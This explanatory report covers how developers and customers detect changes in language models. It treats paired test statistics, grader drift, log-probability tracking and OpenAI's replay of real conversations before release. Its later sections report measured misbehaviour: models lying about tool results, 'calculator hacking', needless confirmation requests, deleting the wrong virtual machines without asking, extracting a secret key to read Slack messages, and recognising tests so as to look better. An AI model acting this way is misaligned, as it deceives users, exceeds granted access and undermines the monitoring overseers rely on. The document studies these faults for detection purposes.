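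Human labels make such decisions expensive. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, propose a method that uses few labels to decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A model grades every answer, and people then label one task at a time until the evidence is conclusive. The method limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when labelling stops.

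Zhou and colleagues found that a common alternative, labeling mostly the tasks where the model grader is unsure, needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This method rarely checks the tasks where the grader is confident, so it takes a long time to rule out large errors there.

### Finding the change responsible

When a new version combines several changes and performs worse, the team can remove one change at a time and re-run the suite. If the score recovers without a particular change, that change is probably the cause. Anthropic found a harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt this way in April 2026. If one change out of eight is responsible, it is faster to test half of them at a time. The team applies four of the changes to the old version, checks whether the score drops, and repeats the process with the half that contains the cause. This takes three rounds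 instead of up to eight. It fails if two changes do harm only in combination and are in different halves.

Removing changes one at a time can miss the cause of a lower score when two changes have the same effect. Suppose a new prompt tells the refund assistant both to "be brief" and to "answer in one sentence", and either instruction alone is enough to make it leave out the return fee. Removing one leaves the other in force, so both appear harmless. If no single removal restores the score, the team should remove related changes together or add each one separately to the old version.

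Running more comparisons also produces more false alarms. If a team tests the removal of each of 20 harmless lines at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of wrongly blaming at least one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on shared questions. The six pairwise comparisons produced at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations. With six real models and 1,497 questions, 5 of 15 comparisons were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 after.

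The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 lines, this lowers the threshold to 0.25% and raises the number of tasks needed in the earlier example from 860 to about 1,600. An approach that needs fewer tasks is to use the first round only to find lines that may have changed, then test those few on fresh tasks.

### How test suites decay

Anthropic distinguishes capability suites, which contain tasks that an agent still struggles with, from regression suites, which contain tasks that it should pass almost every time. Once an agent passes every solvable task in a capability suite, the suite is saturated and cannot measure further improvement. The software company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's coding tests, which allowed one attempt at a short problem, did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Saturation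 can also hide losses, since a new version that handles complicated refund disputes worse may still pass every simple one.

Leakage occurs when a suite's tasks or answers enter a model's training data. The new version usually has more recent training data, so leakage tends to favour it. If it has memorised the answers to 3% of the tasks, all of which it would otherwise fail, the gain cancels out a real drop of 3 points. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for leakage by giving models the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely they reproduced the rest. None of the 22 checks flagged leakage. This test detects only memorised wording, so a better safeguard is to keep some tasks private and regularly compare results on old tasks with results on newly written ones.

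Teams can also fit their system to the suite without leaking anything. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 200 tasks, and any two prompts give different outcomes on 10% of the tasks. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 3 points above the average. If the team keeps that prompt and repeats the exercise every week, the score will rise while users notice no improvement. A second set of tasks, reserved for final decisions, gives a fairer estimate, but the team will start fitting the system to that set too if it consults it often.

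Expected answers also go out of date. After the shop shortens its refund period, the suite will fail a version that gives the new, correct answer and pass a version that still gives the old one. Where possible, the grader should look up the answer in the current policy or database. Better models can also expose flaws in a task. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

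Test suites need maintenance. At Anthropic, a dedicated team looks after the testing software, while experts and product teams write most of the tasks. The company advises reading transcripts of failures to check that each failure is fair. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

### Changing the grader

Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer graders to measure how much an upgrade changes scores. All five upgrades shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school upgraded its grader between two years, its scores could fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

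In benchmarks described in *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. Under a rule such as "release at 80%", the same agent could therefore pass with one grader and fail with the other. The study's remedy is to freeze the grader along with the benchmark.

Hosts can make this impossible by retiring the model. One of Sunkavalli's graders became unavailable during the study. A team can avoid this by running a grader with downloadable weights on its own computers, though the best such models may be weaker than the best hosted ones. A team that relies on a hosted grader should regularly re-grade a fixed set of outputs to check whether the grader has changed. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five upgrades, and the fifth, which caused the smallest shift, needed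 about 100.

If the grader changes, the team can still compare the old and new versions of the system by re-grading stored outputs. Suppose the old refund assistant scored 80% with the old grader and the new assistant scores 76% with the new grader. The team re-grades the old assistant's stored answers with the new grader and gets 74%, so the new assistant scores 2 points higher, not 4 points lower. Re-grading doesn't require running the old assistant, which may no longer exist. For an agent, the team must have stored everything the grader needs, such as the final state of the database as well as the conversation.

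Re-grading can introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined old results from τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Re-grading 800 airline conversations under new rules changed 77 verdicts, shifted models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points and reversed the order of two models. In the telecom part, four scores fell by 59 to 82 points without any error message, although the agents' answers had not changed. Before trusting a new grader, a team should therefore test it on stored answers with known correct verdicts.

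*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a similar check and describes three possible outcomes. If the new grader can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, the team should not use it. If it ranks answers differently from the old one, the team must re-grade the old outputs. The team can subtract the difference in scores only if the new grader shifts them all by the same amount. None of these steps shows that either grader is right. The section on sampling and grading explains how to correct their errors.

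### Choosing which tasks to run

At $0.50 per run, comparing two versions on 860 tasks costs $860. A team that edits its prompt several times a day may want to run a smaller suite for most edits and the full one before each release. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests dividing the number of shared tasks by the number required to detect a given drop. A subset of 430 tasks is half the number needed to detect the 3-point drop in the first paired example. The team should choose the size of the drop in advance rather than use the one it observes.

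Tasks whose outcomes never change make a test suite more expensive to run without helping to detect a loss. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark and found that 5,604 never changed between pass and fail. Removing these almost halved the suite but kept 86% and 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused. The method works because compression mostly disturbs answers that were already uncertain. A broken tool or a bad prompt can make a system fail tasks that it always passed before, so the full suite still needs to run occasionally.

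A random subset can also leave important categories almost untested. If 860 tasks cover 20 categories equally, each category has 43 tasks, and the team could expect to detect a loss in one category only if it reached roughly 20 points. The average score may not reveal such a loss either. In an experiment in *TAME* with deliberately conflicting tasks, 66 of 100 proposed prompt edits raised the average while lowering some category by more than 5 points. Categories where failures have severe consequences therefore need more tasks than they would get in proportion to their traffic.

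When documents change, a team can select more precisely which tasks to re-run. It can run only the retriever, which takes little compute, on every question before and after an upload. If a question retrieves the same text both times, the model's input is unchanged, so only the other questions need new answers and grades.

Teams can also save money by reusing the old version's stored results. A budget of 256 runs then yields 256 paired results instead of 128, because every run goes to the new version. If the team chose the old version because it scored best on these tasks, part of that score was luck, an effect called the winner's curse. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this luck makes the new version look worse by comparison. Under the paper's assumptions, the team is therefore no more likely than usual to approve a harmful update, though it may reject a good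 one more often.

Chen and Li also stop a test as soon as the remaining tasks cannot change the decision. This saved up to 71% of the runs on updates that made a model worse. Their guarantee holds only if the team plans the update without looking at the results it reuses, so it does not cover the common practice of reading the old version's failures, editing the prompt to fix them and testing the new prompt on the same tasks.

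## How customers detect changes that nobody announced

Customers of a hosted model see their requests and the model's answers, but not the configuration that produced those answers. If the host changes the weights, the serving software or a default setting without telling them, they can only infer the change from the answers.

Even when a company announces a change, customers may not know how it will affect the answers they get. Willison (2026) quotes a post of 12 July 2026 in which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company was making GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board", so that subscribers' usage limits would last longer. Sottiaux promised to quantify the effect later, but customers did not know whether the answers would get worse.

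Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on a benchmark of puzzle games. The test had run without two settings that ChatGPT and Codex already used. Turning them on tripled scores on the public tasks and cut the model's output to a sixth.

### Repeating a benchmark every day

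Customers can look for a change most directly by running the same kind of test every day and watching the score. MarginLab, which has no affiliation with the large model developers, does this for Claude Code with 50 coding tasks a day. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project. MarginLab draws its tasks from a subset of the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark selected to reduce the risk that a model has seen the solutions in training.

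MarginLab runs the latest public release of Claude Code without adding its own software, so it tests what customers use. A lower score could therefore come from either the model or the program, but other measurements can help narrow down the cause. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* suggests that if the pass rate falls while tool calls rise, the model may be taking more steps to solve the same tasks. If runs take longer without producing more tokens, the servers may be slow.

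Suppose Claude Code solves 28 of the 50 tasks one day, or 56%. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44/50), or 7.0 points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way, from 42% to 70%. At the same pass rate, the 95% interval for a week of 350 tasks extends about 5 points either way. MarginLab's thresholds for a significant change are similar, at 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400.

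If the true drop equals the threshold, the measured drop will exceed it only about half the time. For the tracker to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a known baseline of 56%, the drop must be about 20 points in one day's results or 7 points in a week's. Claude Code's word limits, which lowered one evaluation by 3%, lasted four days. With 200 tasks over those four days, the interval would have been about 7 points either way, so this kind of tracker would probably have missed the drop.

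Broken tasks also make a decline harder to detect. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* reports that OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, found 30% of its tasks broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. If 30% of a tracker's tasks fail whatever the agent does, a 10-point drop on the rest lowers the overall score by only 7 points. MarginLab's selection may contain fewer broken tasks than the full benchmark.

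### Comparing samples of outputs

A pass rate reduces each answer to a single bit, pass or fail, and discards the rest of the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the full text to test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, at a temperature above 0. The reference can be a copy of the model on one's own computer or the same hosted model at an earlier date.
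3. Collect the same number of answers from the hosted model now.
4. Calculate how much the two sets differ.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the difference, to learn how large it would be by chance.

For step 4, the researchers count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. Write k(P, P) for the average number of matches between two reference answers, k(Q, Q) for the average between two answers from the hosted model, and k(P, Q) for the average between one of each. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the test statistic is:

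D = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to 0. Suppose reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average, hosted answers match each other at 14, and a reference answer matches a hosted one at 11. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles give a value of 4 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

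In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). The test also detected that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code when the prompts asked it to continue Wikipedia articles, so the prompts need not match the subject of the change.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the originals themselves. The test flagged 11 of the 31 as different from the originals, including all of Perplexity's versions. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, apparently because its answers were less varied.

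Passing the test does not prove that two models are identical. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used compression. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The customer generates about 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model and checks where the host's answer ranks among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method moves most of the work to the customer's computer, but customers can't use it on models such as Claude or GPT, whose weights are not public.

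### Tracking token probabilities

Some hosts return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If a change raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%, a customer who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 39,000 requests before the change and as many after it to detect the difference reliably. A customer who sees the probabilities needs only a few requests, provided that the probabilities normally fluctuate little.

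Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a host the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with its 5 to 20 most probable alternatives. They repeat the request, typically ten times before and ten times after a possible change. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value in that list. They then average each token's log probability over each period and calculate:

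S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after, and m is the number of tokens. If three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Batching alone makes the probabilities fluctuate. Shuffling the replies between the two periods, as in model equality testing, shows whether a value this large could be due to chance.

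The researchers compared the methods on 290 altered copies of five small models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. The costs are for one round of queries every hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
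|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |
| Token-probability tracking, one prompt | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |

Tracking's advantage over the benchmark is much clearer in cost than in detection accuracy, where the two methods' intervals overlap. The benchmark did better than it would have if the researchers had compared only average scores. They compared accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions could not hide losses on others. Model equality testing scored low partly because many of the changes were tiny. Tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, the benchmark one in 16, and model equality testing one in two.

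Cost matters because monitoring has to continue for months. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Token probabilities let Chauvin and colleagues query 189 hosted models from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

No company confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found no such change in 19 models hosted by OpenAI, but this rule would have missed smaller changes.

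Researchers found that only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops an alternative test for the rest that uses only the first token of each answer. Hosts can interfere with such tests, for example by recognising a test prompt such as the letter "x" and returning a stored reply.

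Tests of the model's interface also miss changes in the product around it. During Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026, a tracker that sent "x" to Opus 4.6 would have found nothing unusual.

### Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code sessions

Session logs can show such faults because they record real use, including long or resumed sessions. During the complaints about Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of session logs on GitHub. According to InfoQ, it covered 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude increasingly edited code without first researching it, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

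Both findings are consistent with the lower reasoning effort and the deleted reasoning that Anthropic later identified. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, but notes that the postmortem does not verify every claim in the audit.

Logs alone can't establish what caused such a shift. A developer who finishes designing a program and starts fixing small bugs will need less research before each edit, even if the model stays the same. The number of tool calls also overstates the amount of independent evidence, since each session contains 34 on average and calls within a session are related. The audit is therefore strongest as evidence that Claude's behaviour in these sessions changed, while Anthropic's dates and tests are better evidence of why it changed.

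Logs may also contain evidence of problems that a host's explanation leaves out. Users on Reddit noticed in detailed logs that Claude Code sent tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic did not discuss this in its postmortem.

### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

Collecting complaints takes less effort than any of these methods, but complaints are much harder to interpret. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, users who had praised the model began to give way to others who said it had become less intelligent. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, reports that users in China seemed worst affected and that many believed they were being sent to a weaker model. Users elsewhere complained mostly about failed connections. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate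 limits as possible causes, but gives no measurements.

According to the article's headline, OpenAI has begun to fix the problem. The evidence is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, which some users said had helped a little. The article doesn't quote OpenAI as saying that the model had declined, and an app update can improve a product for many other reasons.

A model can draw many complaints even when it has not changed. Suppose it fails on 5% of requests and each user sends 40 requests a day. A typical user sees two failures a day, but about one in 20 sees five or more. Among a million users, that is nearly 50,000 people every day. A popular post about a decline gives them a reason to report their failures. 快科技 itself says that such problems appear within days of every new model's release, so seeing them after this one is weak evidence of a specific fault.

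The complaints could still be right. Users complained about Claude in August 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and both times Anthropic eventually found faults. People in China and elsewhere could easily test the claim that Chinese users received a weaker model by sending the same prompts in the same hour and comparing the answers with a two-sample test.

快科技 recommends a web page that attempts something similar. The page gives the model three random challenges and tries to identify it from its habits when choosing "random" numbers. This is better evidence than a general impression, but a positive result means little until someone has measured how often the page misidentifies known models.

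### When a difference is harmful

A statistical test can show that a model has changed without showing that it has become worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the difference in outputs and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). One change that Chauvin and colleagues detected altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, and was probably a superficial change in how the software represents text.

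Whether a real difference is harmful can also depend on the customer. Less varied answers may suit a shop that wants its refund assistant to be consistent, but not an advertising agency that asks for 20 slogans and picks the best.

To measure the harm from a change, a customer has to run its own tasks on the changed model and compare the results with saved answers from the old version. A cheap tracker can show when to repeat this test. Running 860 tasks every night at $0.50 each would cost about $157,000 a year. Chauvin and colleagues' tracker raised less than one alarm per model per year, so testing only after an alarm would require far fewer runs. Occasional scheduled tests are still necessary because a tracker that checks only the first token can miss changes such as shorter answers.

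## Replaying real conversations through a new version before release

Customers usually learn of a change only after it has reached them, but a developer that keeps past conversations can look for faults before release by giving the same user messages to a new version and grading its responses. Suppose a customer asked the refund assistant in June whether a worn coat qualifies for a refund. The team deletes the old assistant's answer and everything after it, and the new version answers instead. If the team does this with 10,000 conversations and finds errors in 120 of the new answers, it can expect an error rate of about 1.2% after release, as long as customers keep asking similar things.

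In June 2026, OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, its form of traffic replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe and test the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### The five steps

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
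3. Run an automated audit over these responses to look for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new faults to the list, fix the instructions that a grader will use for each one, and record how often each fault occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the first section's notation, replay estimates R(c′, Q), where Q is the mix of requests users sent to the old version. The graders must stay the same in steps 4 and 5, because changing a grader can shift the rates by itself.

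### The study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation, and it could also read the chain of thought when grading for misalignment.

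The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

One alternative to replay was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that had provoked faults in earlier models. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The other alternative was simply to assume that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

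### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay and the challenging prompts had nine categories in common across three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

The evidence for replay's advantage is weaker than it appears from those figures. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict any change. The two methods disagreed in only five cases. Replay was right in all five, but if the methods were equally accurate, one or the other would be right in all five about 6% of the time by chance. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

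Replay also forecasts how common each fault will be. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of fault and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may reflect that some faults are always hundreds of times as common as others, which the old rates would also show.

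The comparison with old rates is therefore the harder test, and replay did not pass it. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would predict GPT-5.4's faults better than GPT-5.2's real rates would. They scored each forecast p against the K faults found in N real responses:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

The loss is large when the forecast gave the observed count a low probability. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for some categories.

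| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

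Replay predicted that false reports about tools would triple, which the old rate could not do. Replay came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer most wants advance warning of large changes, but it does not know beforehand which categories will change, so it cannot choose the better method for each one.

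OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the team revised them after the model's release. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

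The forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either old rates or challenging prompts. If replay had no advantage, a result at least as favourable would occur by chance 64% of the time against old rates and 13% of the time against challenging prompts. After all corrections, the second figure is 4.7%, below the usual 5% threshold, but the paper warns against calling this result confirmatory.

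### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers know of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it before release. The older conversations did not need to contain the behavior, because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary requests.

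This is one success, and it involved a fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000 responses. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. That supports the prediction only if the audit detects every kind of fault that appears at least ten times, which the researchers assumed.

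Replay was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem became three times as common as in GPT-5.2, but a team relying on the forecast would have expected it almost to disappear.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users send different messages to the new model. After release, a developer can separate the two by replaying the new model's own conversations through the new model. Write r_old for the fault rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, r_own for the rate when it answers messages from its own, and r_real for the rate in real use. Then:

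r_old/r_real = (r_old/r_own) × (r_own/r_real)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, since the model and the replay environment are the same. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the inputs are the same. Suppose r_real is 40, r_own is 10 and r_old is 8. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 4, and changed inputs lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the total error is a factor of 5. If r_old were 20 instead, the two errors would partly cancel and the forecast would be off by only a factor of 2.

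For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment but can't know in advance what users will ask.

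Developers can reduce the error from an unrealistic replay environment by replaying the old model too and using only the change between the two models. When GPT-5.2 answered the same messages in the replay environment, its harassment rate was 37.6, below its real rate of 56.0. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5, or 97% as high. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54, which is closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. The correction works only if the environment distorts both models' rates equally. For sexual content, it would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

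Fault rates also vary while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that in the typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one deployment and the next, although the largest changes mostly came with a new model. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during the deployments, so changes in what users requested explain only part of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent traffic may give better forecasts. The variation also makes forecasts harder to check, because the apparent error depends partly on which weeks the real rate comes from.

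### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare how often this recognition could affect GPT-5.2's responses in production traffic, replayed conversations and traditional tests. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors read the model's chain of thought, one looking for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and the other for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

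| Measure | Production | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

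Replayed chats resemble real ones because everything the model reads before it answers comes from a real conversation. Only the environment can reveal that the chat is a replay. Replay is therefore a good way to avoid artificial prompts in ordinary chat, but agents also read what their tools return, and a replay has to simulate some of that output.

### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's actions can have real-world effects, so a developer cannot simply run them again. If the refund assistant replayed June's conversations with its real tools, it might issue June's refunds a second time. The order database will also have changed since then. OpenAI faces a harder form of this problem with coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task and could leak or delete data during the test.

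OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write what each tool would have returned. This tool simulator receives four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it can repeat the real result if the new model makes the same call, including failures such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
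- access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

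A convincing result may still be wrong. When the new model acts differently from the old one, the original conversation is less of a guide and the simulator has to invent more. Those are often the cases a tester most wants to see. A stronger check is to replay a model's own tasks and compare the simulated fault rate with the real one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and found similar rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also compares replay results with real use. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one real case, the user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, but it could not find them and deleted work on three others without asking. The match is encouraging, but some of the replayed conversations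 came from internal use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based entirely on an older model's traffic.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misalignment in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

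Some of the decrease could come from faults that the monitor missed. The monitor judges misalignment from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's. This difference matters most for subtle deception, since OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are often recognisable without the chain of thought.

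The other complication is evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may show these signs more often in any setting, or it may have detected that the tools were simulated. Comparing its replayed tasks with its own later traffic would help distinguish these explanations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but this filter misses any awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

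OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated tasks for real ones 42.6% of the time. However, this result measures Sol's ability to recognise simulated tasks, and Astra may be better at it. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in production and in replay, which is some evidence that the simulator is realistic.

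A bigger problem with tests built from scratch is that the model may recognise it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

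### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations from WildChat could substitute for private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

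For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison, but a release decision often depends on smaller differences.

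Most WildChat conversations are short and do not involve agents, which is the dataset's main weakness. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for six faults linked to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the other faults. Even so, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one.

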